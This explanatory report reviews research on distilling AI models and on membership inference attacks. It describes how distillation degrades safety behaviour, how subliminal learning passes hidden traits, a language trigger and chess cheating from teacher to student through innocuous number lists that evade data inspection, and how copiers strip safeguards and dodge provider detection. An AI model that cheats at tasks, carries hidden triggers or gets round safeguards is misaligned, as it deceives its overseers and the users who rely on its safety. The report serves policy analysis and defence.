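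Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, copied the medical model Meditron-7B using only harmless questions. They sent it 48,000 queries, kept 25,000 of the answers, and trained an open model from Meta on them for about $12. The copy imitated Meditron-7B's medical answers well. On harmful prompts, it gave unsafe output 86% of the time, compared with 66% for Meditron-7B and 46% for the open model before this training.

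The teacher fails two times in three, so it has little safety to pass on, and we can learn little from the experiment about copying good safeguards. The comparison with the open model is more informative because it shows that training on harmless answers can damage the safeguards a student already had. The hand-written test set had only 50 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of damage across several model families after distillation on harmless tasks.

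An obvious remedy would be to include the teacher's refusals in the training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried exactly that. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, in ten languages, and trained three open models on its replies. They then counted unsafe answers to 3,150 new prompts:

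| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The teacher's own rate was 3.1%. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but the increase for Llama could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the increases to the roughly one-third of the teacher's replies that discussed a dangerous topic carefully instead of simply declining. Removing those replies made the increases smaller and in some cases reversed them.

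A student model can keep its teacher's safeguards if its developer wants it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that passes on a teacher's refusals of harmful requests without its refusals of harmless ones. But an illicit copier has little reason to do this. Anyone who holds a copy's weights can also train out any refusals that remain, so inherited safeguards would protect only against users who reach the copy through someone else's service.

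### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer traits that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with malicious tendencies sometimes gave malicious answers.

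The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and not when their bases differed. A short calculation explains why a shared base helps. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each output on the training text responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

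η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the product with Δ:

Δ · (η · JᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|².

Because a square cannot be negative, the step on any text, even a list of numbers, either moves the student in the teacher's direction or doesn't move it along that direction at all. A student with a different base has a different J, so the square no longer appears.

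Later work has found that the effect is real but depends on the details of training and testing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw it only with LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed a large difference between the methods. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But they found that much more data could produce the effect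 in full training too, so it is not limited to LoRA.

A trait can pass between models that don't share a base, though the effect is often weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small open models. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any untreated student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two unrelated model families. But in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a separately trained sibling of the teacher's base acquired the trait just as well as a student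 that shared the base.

Experiments have now shown that students can pick up skills, hidden triggers and cheating from a teacher, as well as favourite animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase and then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a student trained on a teacher's number lists picked up a hidden trigger. The teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

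This channel is probably weak when an outsider copies Claude or GPT into an unrelated open model, because the bases differ. It matters more when a company distils its own large model into smaller versions built on the same base. A clean test result for one of these versions does not show that the next would pass, so each needs its own test.

Subliminal learning also complicates the argument that copying is a reason to regulate data. An inspector who read every line of the training data would find only harmless numbers, but a capability test on the student could detect the improved letter counting or the cheating. The French trigger would be harder to find, since a tester would notice it only by happening to use the right names.

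### Testing the copy itself

The simplest reply to the copying argument is that a regulator can test the copy. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with Kimi K3, a model from one of the accused companies, testing its ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32% on the benchmark, ahead of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at 24%. But on 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

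The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. If a provider's safeguards refuse most requests for attack code, a copier would collect few examples of it. The student model would then improve at the ordinary programming it saw but lag at the hardest attacks. In that case, an API's safeguards would make the dangerous skill harder to copy, as well as keeping dangerous answers from customers. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it operated here.

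That protection may not last long. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published its model's weights in November. AISI had estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at such tasks, and the new result suggests that the gap has broadly held.

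So foreign regulators were able to measure what the model could do, but acting on the results is harder. As AISI notes, users of a published model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies they have downloaded. A test before publication could lead to a ban or to conditions, but only if the regulator has power over the developer. The European AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, but it does little about a developer that stays out of the European market or a group that privately makes a copy and never announces it.

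### Laws that name distilled models

A law can also list distilled models as a separate category. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those at a computing cost above $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, so the June text is an example of how to draft such a clause but may not match the duties now in force.

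The student in the threshold example might fall outside even this clause. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3 at about $5.6 million. At the same cost per operation, training the student would cost about $3 million. Someone who began with a downloaded model would spend far less. A lower limit would cover more copies, but also many cheap models that pose no danger.

Such a clause also requires proof of where a model came from. In the known cases, the evidence was in the teacher model's access logs, and the accused companies have not confirmed it. A rule triggered by a dangerous test result avoids this problem because it applies whether the developer distilled the model, stole it or built it independently.

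The American measures of 2026 instead try to prevent copying. In April, according to ASIS International, the White House published a memo in which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious use, alter the responses that suspected copiers receive, and share information about them, but none of these recommendations puts a duty on the maker of a copy.

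### Defences against distillation

Providers have mostly tried to recognise copiers by their behaviour. Anthropic looks for many coordinated accounts sending large volumes of repetitive prompts that target one narrow skill. It has built classifiers to detect attempts to draw out a model's reasoning, and tightened its checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often abuse. After the July campaign, OpenAI banned the accounts involved, fixed the flaw that exposed its models' reasoning and expanded its monitoring, according to Johnson.

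These campaigns are hard to detect because each request can look legitimate. One prompt Anthropic gives as an example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any paying customer might do. A provider can alter its responses to users it suspects, but if it suspects the wrong person, it gives a legitimate customer or an outside safety tester worse answers without telling them. The agencies also reported that the companies running these campaigns check the quality of the responses they collect to detect such tampering.

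Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measurement of how much its defences reduce what a copier gains, and the public record contains only rough indications. OpenAI stopped the July campaign 27 days after the first low-level activity, though only a few days after it had grown large. Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges by the time of the February announcement. Anthropic described its new defences in that announcement, yet it later reported to SCSP that operators linked to Alibaba had obtained 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is larger than that of the three earlier campaigns combined.

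## How does membership inference work?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's file, learns only whether the model was trained on it. That can still be sensitive. The MIT lecture *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a model trained only on patients with HIV, where membership reveals a person's diagnosis. If a hospital had trained the model on all its patients, the same attack would reveal only that the person had been treated there.

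*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces membership inference to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics about a group of genomes could reveal whether a particular genome was in the group.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a referee and an attacker:

1. The referee picks a record and flips a coin.
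2. On heads, the referee adds the record to the training data. On tails, the referee leaves it out.
3. The referee trains a model on the data.
4. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

An attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time, so any higher accuracy must come from the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different setup, in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker sees a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population.

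Two rates measure how well the attacker does. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Yeom and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate to get the attacker's "advantage", which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

### Guessing from the loss

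Training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the training data, so records in that data ("members") tend to have a lower loss than other records. In the simplest attack, which researchers credit to Yeom and colleagues, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record is a member if the loss is below a threshold. If the developer has published the model's average training loss, the attacker can use that as the threshold.

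This attack works best on models that overfit, meaning that they do much better on their training data than on new data. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" whenever a model sorts a record into the correct category. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attacker's advantage, the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged, equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. If the model correctly classifies 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the attacker has an advantage of 19 percentage points.

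A model can leak membership information without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues designed a malicious training program that hides membership information in a model's answers to special queries. Image classifiers trained this way lost very little accuracy. An inspector who checked only how well such a model handled new data would find nothing wrong.

### Learning from reference models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to detect membership. They first trained reference models, which they called shadow models, on data similar to the target's. Because they had chosen the training data, they knew which records were members. They trained the classifier to distinguish the reference models' outputs on members from those on non-members, then applied it to the target's outputs.

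They tried this on models that they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Half the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for some of the Google models:

| Training data | Model's accuracy on training data | Model's accuracy on new data | Flagged records that were members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, 100 customer types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
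| Shopping records, 2 customer types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Texas hospital stays | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Census records | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack worked well when the model overfitted but did little better than guessing when it did not. Overfitting did not fully explain the leakage. On the shopping data with 100 customer types, Amazon's default model had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than Google's but leaked less. The median share of flagged records that were members was 74% for Amazon and 94% for Google.

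The attack also worked without real shopping records. Shokri and colleagues trained the reference models on artificial records, which they made by searching for inputs that the target classified confidently. About 90% of the records the attack flagged were still in the target's training data.

They also tested defences on models of their own. Returning only a label, without probabilities, cut the attack's accuracy on shopping data from 92% to 66%. Moderate regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. Stronger regularisation nearly defeated the attack but made the model less accurate.

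### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold treats all records alike, although some are much easier than others. A model may correctly label an ordinary photograph of a horse whether or not that photograph was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The loss attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership.

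The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares the target model's loss on a record with the loss expected for that particular record. The attacker trains many reference models, half with the record and half without it, and measures each model's loss on the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's losses and checks which curve makes the target model's loss more likely.

Suppose the models trained with a record have a mean loss of 2.0 on it, those trained without it have a mean of 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The target's loss is 2.2. The height of a bell curve at a point x is proportional to

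exp(−(x − mean)² / (2 × standard deviation²)),

so the two heights are

with the record: exp(−0.2² / 0.5) = exp(−0.08) = 0.92

without the record: exp(−0.8² / 0.5) = exp(−1.28) = 0.28.

The ratio is about 3.3, so the observed loss is 3.3 times as likely if the target trained on the record. Suppose an easier record has means of 1.0 and 1.5 and the same standard deviation. If the target's loss on it is 1.6, the ratio is about 0.5, which is evidence against membership. An attack that used a single loss threshold would have ranked this record as the more likely member because its loss is lower than the first record's 2.2.

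The real attack converts p, the probability the model gives to the correct label, to ln(p / (1 − p)), because the raw loss does not follow a bell curve. The same conversion exposes the weights of a logistic regression.

Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks by how many members each could find while wrongly flagging only one in every thousand non-members. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 categories.

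| Attack | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 | Overall accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

The three attacks have similar overall accuracy, but only LiRA confidently identifies a substantial number of people's records.

Unusual records are the most at risk. When Carlini and colleagues added mislabelled photographs to the training data, they were much easier to detect than normal ones, because a model would confidently give the wrong label only if it had trained on that example.

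Access to a model's weights adds little to membership inference. Using the model's gradients, which show how each weight would change in response to a record, improved the attack on average but did not help it find more members at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) also calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones. An inspector with full access to a model may therefore be little better at identifying its training records than a customer who can see its probabilities.

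### Error rates and base rates

An attacker can always catch more members by accepting more false alarms. Suppose every record behaved like the first one in the LiRA example, and the attacker flagged it whenever the target's loss was below a cutoff:

| Cutoff | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 66% | 5.5% |
| 1.84 | 37% | 1% |
| 1.46 | 14% | 0.1% |

Researchers often summarise an attack's performance across all possible cutoffs in one number, the AUC. It is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. Here the AUC is about 0.92.

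An attack with a low AUC can still seriously compromise some people's privacy. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that determines with certainty whether each person in a known 0.1% was in the training data, and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, yet it completely exposes those few people. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone has the same average accuracy but is practically useless.

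Even a good attack can produce mostly false alarms if few of the candidates are members. Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and try it on 100,000 records:

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |
| One in a thousand | 20 | 999 | 2% |

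Most published experiments, including those of Shokri and colleagues, use the first row's proportion. Their best attack on Google's shopping model found nearly every member and, judging from its precision, wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If only one candidate in a thousand had been a member, about 1.4% of the flagged records would have been members, instead of 93.5%.

When few of the candidate records are members, an attack needs a very low false-positive rate for most of the records it flags to be members. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA found only 2.2% of the members of CIFAR-10, but if one in every thousand candidates were a member, about 69% of the records it flagged would be members. Base rates matter even more to someone using membership inference as evidence against a developer, because a false positive would mean accusing the developer falsely.

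### What differential privacy guarantees

Developers can defend against particular attacks, but someone may later invent a better one. Differential privacy limits how well any membership inference attack can work by adding randomness to training so that no single record has much effect on the trained model.

Take two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

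P(model is in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, without the record) + δ,

and the same holds with the two data sets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, while δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

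true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is negligible, the caps are:

| ε | e^ε | Most members an attack can find at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.001% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.007% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful cap | 3% |

With ε = 8, the guarantee is very weak. Even the 3% cap in the last column is higher than the 2.2% that LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10 models trained without the guarantee.

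A high ε does not prove that a model leaks, because ε only bounds the worst case. Carlini and colleagues found that training with very small amounts of noise reduced LiRA to guessing, even though the provable ε was enormous. This result does not guarantee protection against a stronger attack.

Differential privacy also poses a problem for model-based governance, because it is a property of the training procedure. Training with and without privacy protection could in principle produce the same weights. An inspector who has only the finished model might disprove a claimed ε by finding an attack that succeeds more often than ε allows, but failing to find one would not confirm the claim. Confirming it requires the training code and records of how the developer used it.

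### What private training costs

The usual method calculates how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the combined result. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that handling each example separately takes much more memory and time than ordinary training. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches of examples.

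The announcement introduced a language model of the same name with 1 billion weights, the largest open model at the time that a developer had trained privately from the start. Each training step used about 518,000 passages of text on average. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

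| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

VaultGemma has a privacy guarantee of ε at most 2, and Google described the resulting loss in performance as about five years of progress. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorisation, but detected some in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison.

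The guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. Google counted repeated passages separately, and its sampling could include a document up to seven times. For a passage that appears twice, the effective ε is 4, and the cap on an attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%; with three copies, there is effectively no cap.

Private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a 6-billion-weight model further on Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure was 32.9% before any of this training, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently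 learned nothing useful about these topics. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times. The protection is partly meant to have this effect, since a rare fact in the training data may well be private information about someone.

Privacy protection can reduce performance much less when the private data has a limited role. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private records only to decide how much of each public data set to train on. Across 14 medical tasks, making this choice with differential privacy at ε = 1 performed about as well as making it without protection. An audit found evidence of leakage equivalent to an ε of at most 0.13, but this kind of audit can only give a lower bound on leakage.

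### Does distillation hide the teacher's data?

A student model is not trained on its teacher's training data, so developers have sometimes proposed distillation as a privacy measure. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* by running LiRA on student models to identify which examples were in the teachers' training data.

On average, the student models leaked less than their teacher models, but many records gained almost no protection. For one record in twenty, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on photographs, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records.

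Information about a record can survive because training on that record changes the teacher's outputs for other inputs. In one case, Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only its predictions for ten other images. Most of the ten were not birds but had similar red colouring, and a teacher trained on the parrot was slightly more likely to label them as birds.

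An unauthorised copy could therefore expose people in the original model's training data, even if the original's owner later blocked the copier. However, the test conditions favoured the attacker, because the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities and the strongest attack required knowing the student's training inputs. Someone who distils a commercial chatbot usually gets only text, which probably reveals less about the original's training data.

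### How serious is the risk in practice?

Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a privacy researcher, argues that people overstate the danger of membership inference. According to Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown*, he says an attacker can draw a firm conclusion about someone only if two conditions hold. First, the training data must cover the whole population. Otherwise, the matching record might belong to someone else with the same visible traits. Second, everyone who shares those traits must also have the same confidential attribute. Otherwise, the attacker can't tell which value belongs to the target. Real training data rarely meets both conditions.

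He also argues that a convincing attack should work on a model that does not overfit and performs well on new data, and should give reliable answers with reasonable resources. In his view, no published attack meets all four requirements.

His conditions fit an attacker who knows a few facts about someone, such as their age and postcode. They are less reassuring if the attacker has a detailed record that is almost certainly unique to that person, such as a genome or a long medical history. And if a model was trained only on data from patients with HIV, learning that someone's record is in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

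LiRA nearly meets the four requirements, at least for small models. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was about 92% accurate on new images, and they trained it with standard methods to reduce overfitting. LiRA also worked on CIFAR-10 models that another developer had trained and published. Training 256 reference models at six minutes each takes about 26 hours. Domingo-Ferrer could fairly reply that the classifier still overfitted somewhat, since it classified all its training images correctly.

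Cost is a much bigger obstacle for large models, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a frontier language model. Attackers also need suitable data for their reference models. Wu and Cao call this requirement a practical limit on such attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA identified fewer members when the reference data came from a different source.

The risk is probably greatest for small, specialised models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that hospitals often train models on data from few patients, which encourages memorisation. These models take few resources to imitate, and membership in their training data is more likely to reveal a diagnosis. They would also fall far below any compute threshold, so rules aimed at the largest models would not cover them.

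A developer can measure this risk before releasing a model by running LiRA and counting its errors. This is easier for the developer than for an attacker because the developer knows which records are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. Checking this ratio takes less compute than running LiRA because it doesn't require training any reference models.

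## Does membership inference work on large language models?

In published tests, membership inference does little better than guessing on most of the text used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. This result supports the verification argument. The attack does much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller collections developers use afterwards to adapt a model to a particular job, which supports the leakage argument.

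### Five cheap attacks on Pythia

Few people can afford LiRA's reference models when the target is a large language model, so Duan and colleagues tested five attacks that use only existing models. All five start from the target model's loss on a passage:

- The loss attack flags passages with a low loss.
- The reference attack subtracts a second language model's loss on the same passage, because some text is easy for any model to predict.
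- The compression attack divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression, because repetitive text is also easy to predict.
- The neighbourhood attack compares the loss with the losses on slightly altered copies of the passage.
- Min-K% looks only at the tokens in the passage that the model found least likely.

The targets were the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion weights. Their training data, the Pile, is a public collection of text from many sources, with a separate test portion that the models never trained on. Duan and colleagues took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion, so both came from the same sources and the same period. These are the AUCs for the largest model, where 0.5 is guessing:

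| Source of the text | Loss attack | Reference attack | Compression attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.506 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.481 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.690 |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. Larger models were slightly easier to attack. On Wikipedia, the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.504 against a model with 70 million weights to 0.579 against one with 12 billion.

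The reference attack was usually the best of the five, but most of the reference models that Duan and colleagues tried worked poorly. A good reference model must be trained on the same kind of data as the target, but not on the same documents. Such a model is hard to find because most developers collect whatever they can from the same web.

### Why most text leaves so little trace

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it only once, so any one passage has little effect on the weights. They tested this on copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. The attacks improved quickly over the first few thousand steps, then got worse as the models trained on more text. In another family of models, trained for different numbers of passes over their data, the attacks' success rose steadily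 with each extra pass.

The second explanation is that non-members look a lot like members. In medical papers from the test portion, 41% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure was 77%. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, Min-K%'s AUC on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. They don't recommend this as a test, because it selects non-members that are unusually unlike the training data.

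Overlap cannot be the whole story. GitHub code had more of it than medical papers and was still much easier to attack.

The overlap also makes it less clear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each of a set of training passages with a random one, then ran the reference attack with a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary non-members. The attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages as members, even though only one token in each had changed. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with ones of similar meaning, a milder change, the attack still missed most passages, flagging 8.2% of those from Wikipedia and 4.0% of those from scientific preprints.

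An outsider who uses membership inference to enforce a rule about data may have a slightly different copy of a document from the one the developer used, because of a correction or a change of format. A negative result would then be very weak evidence that the model had not learned from the document.

### Attacks that detected dates

Several earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7, and some of about 0.8, on pre-training data. Most of the researchers did not know exactly what the target models had trained on, so they treated text from before a model's training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members.

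Text written after a model was trained is harder for it to predict than older text, whether or not the model trained on the older text, because new articles contain new names, events and terms. An attack can therefore score well on a test that compares the two just by telling old writing from new.

Duan and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They kept members from a Wikipedia snapshot taken before March 2020, but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of every attack on the largest Pythia model rose:

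| Attack | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

The model had not changed, so the gain came entirely from the choice of non-members. Duan and colleagues could not recreate the earlier papers' exact experiments, and they left open whether dates explain all of the earlier success.

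*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) offers a simple check for this flaw. A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members by their text alone, without querying the model. If it succeeds, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to training, and an attack's score on them doesn't show that it can detect training data. In the paper, blind baselines did better than the published attacks. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 review by Meeus and colleagues also found that some benchmarks may label passages wrongly and that many experiments use models unlike those that companies deploy.

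### Attacks that need only text

The date flaw is hardest to avoid with commercial models, because outsiders have no list of the documents used in training. Many of these models also return only text, which rules out any attack based on loss. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an attack that needs only text. They gave a model the first half of a document and asked it for a continuation, usually 50 times. They scored each continuation by how much of the real second half it reproduced in matching runs of words, and kept the highest score.

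They tried this on two sets of Wikipedia text. The first contained articles written before 2017 and different articles written after March 2024. The second contained old and new versions of the same articles, so the topics stayed the same.

| Model | AUC, different articles | AUC, versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
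| LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

GPT-4's apparent vulnerability nearly vanished in the second test. This may be partly because its training data runs to late 2023 and could include versions of an article close to the newest one. The 0.64 for the two older models isn't clear evidence of membership either, because the versions still differ in age by at least seven years.

The attack did even better on books, with an AUC of up to 0.93 against GPT-3.5 Instruct. But the presumed members were famous works and the non-members were books published after 2023, so the two groups differed in fame as well as age. People quote famous books widely online, so a model could learn those passages without training on the books themselves.

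The text-only attack is weak in tests where the true members are known. Hallinan and colleagues got AUCs of 0.53 to 0.54 with it on Pythia models and the Pile. The reference attack, with a smaller Pythia model as the reference, did a little better in the same test and reached 0.62 on the largest model.

### What happens with reference models?

These poor results could mean that pre-training leaves little trace of most passages, or only that attacks using little compute fail to detect it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using LiRA, which requires much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights and ran LiRA with 128 of them against each target model.

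The text came from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. For each model, the researchers trained on a random half of a fixed pool of passages and left out the other half, so members and non-members had the same mix of dates and sources. The target models were trained for one pass over their data, with 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computation.

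| Weights in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Training therefore leaves a faint trace that a strong attack can find more often than chance. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2% in the one case where Hayes and colleagues tried it, so more computing of the same kind would hardly help. They had expected similar results at every model size, because the amount of data grew in step with the model, and they have no firm explanation for the uneven pattern. The amount of data also mattered. A model with 140 million weights that trained once on about 1 million passages, instead of the usual 7 million, had an AUC of 0.753.

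Even the attack's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-weight model's training data, 713 were. Picking at random would have found about 500, because half of all the candidates were in the training data. None of the 713 was practical to extract from the model. Shuffling the training data differently could have changed LiRA's answer for many passages.

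Repeating the training data clearly raised the AUC. Hayes and colleagues trained one model with 44 million weights once on a full data set and another of the same size twice on half of it, so both received the same amount of training. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. In a longer experiment, a model with 140 million weights was trained on the same data ten times, and the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

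These gains are less alarming than they look, because in the two-pass experiment the attack found no more members at very low false-positive rates after the second pass than after the first. It got better at ranking passages overall, but not at confidently identifying particular passages as members.

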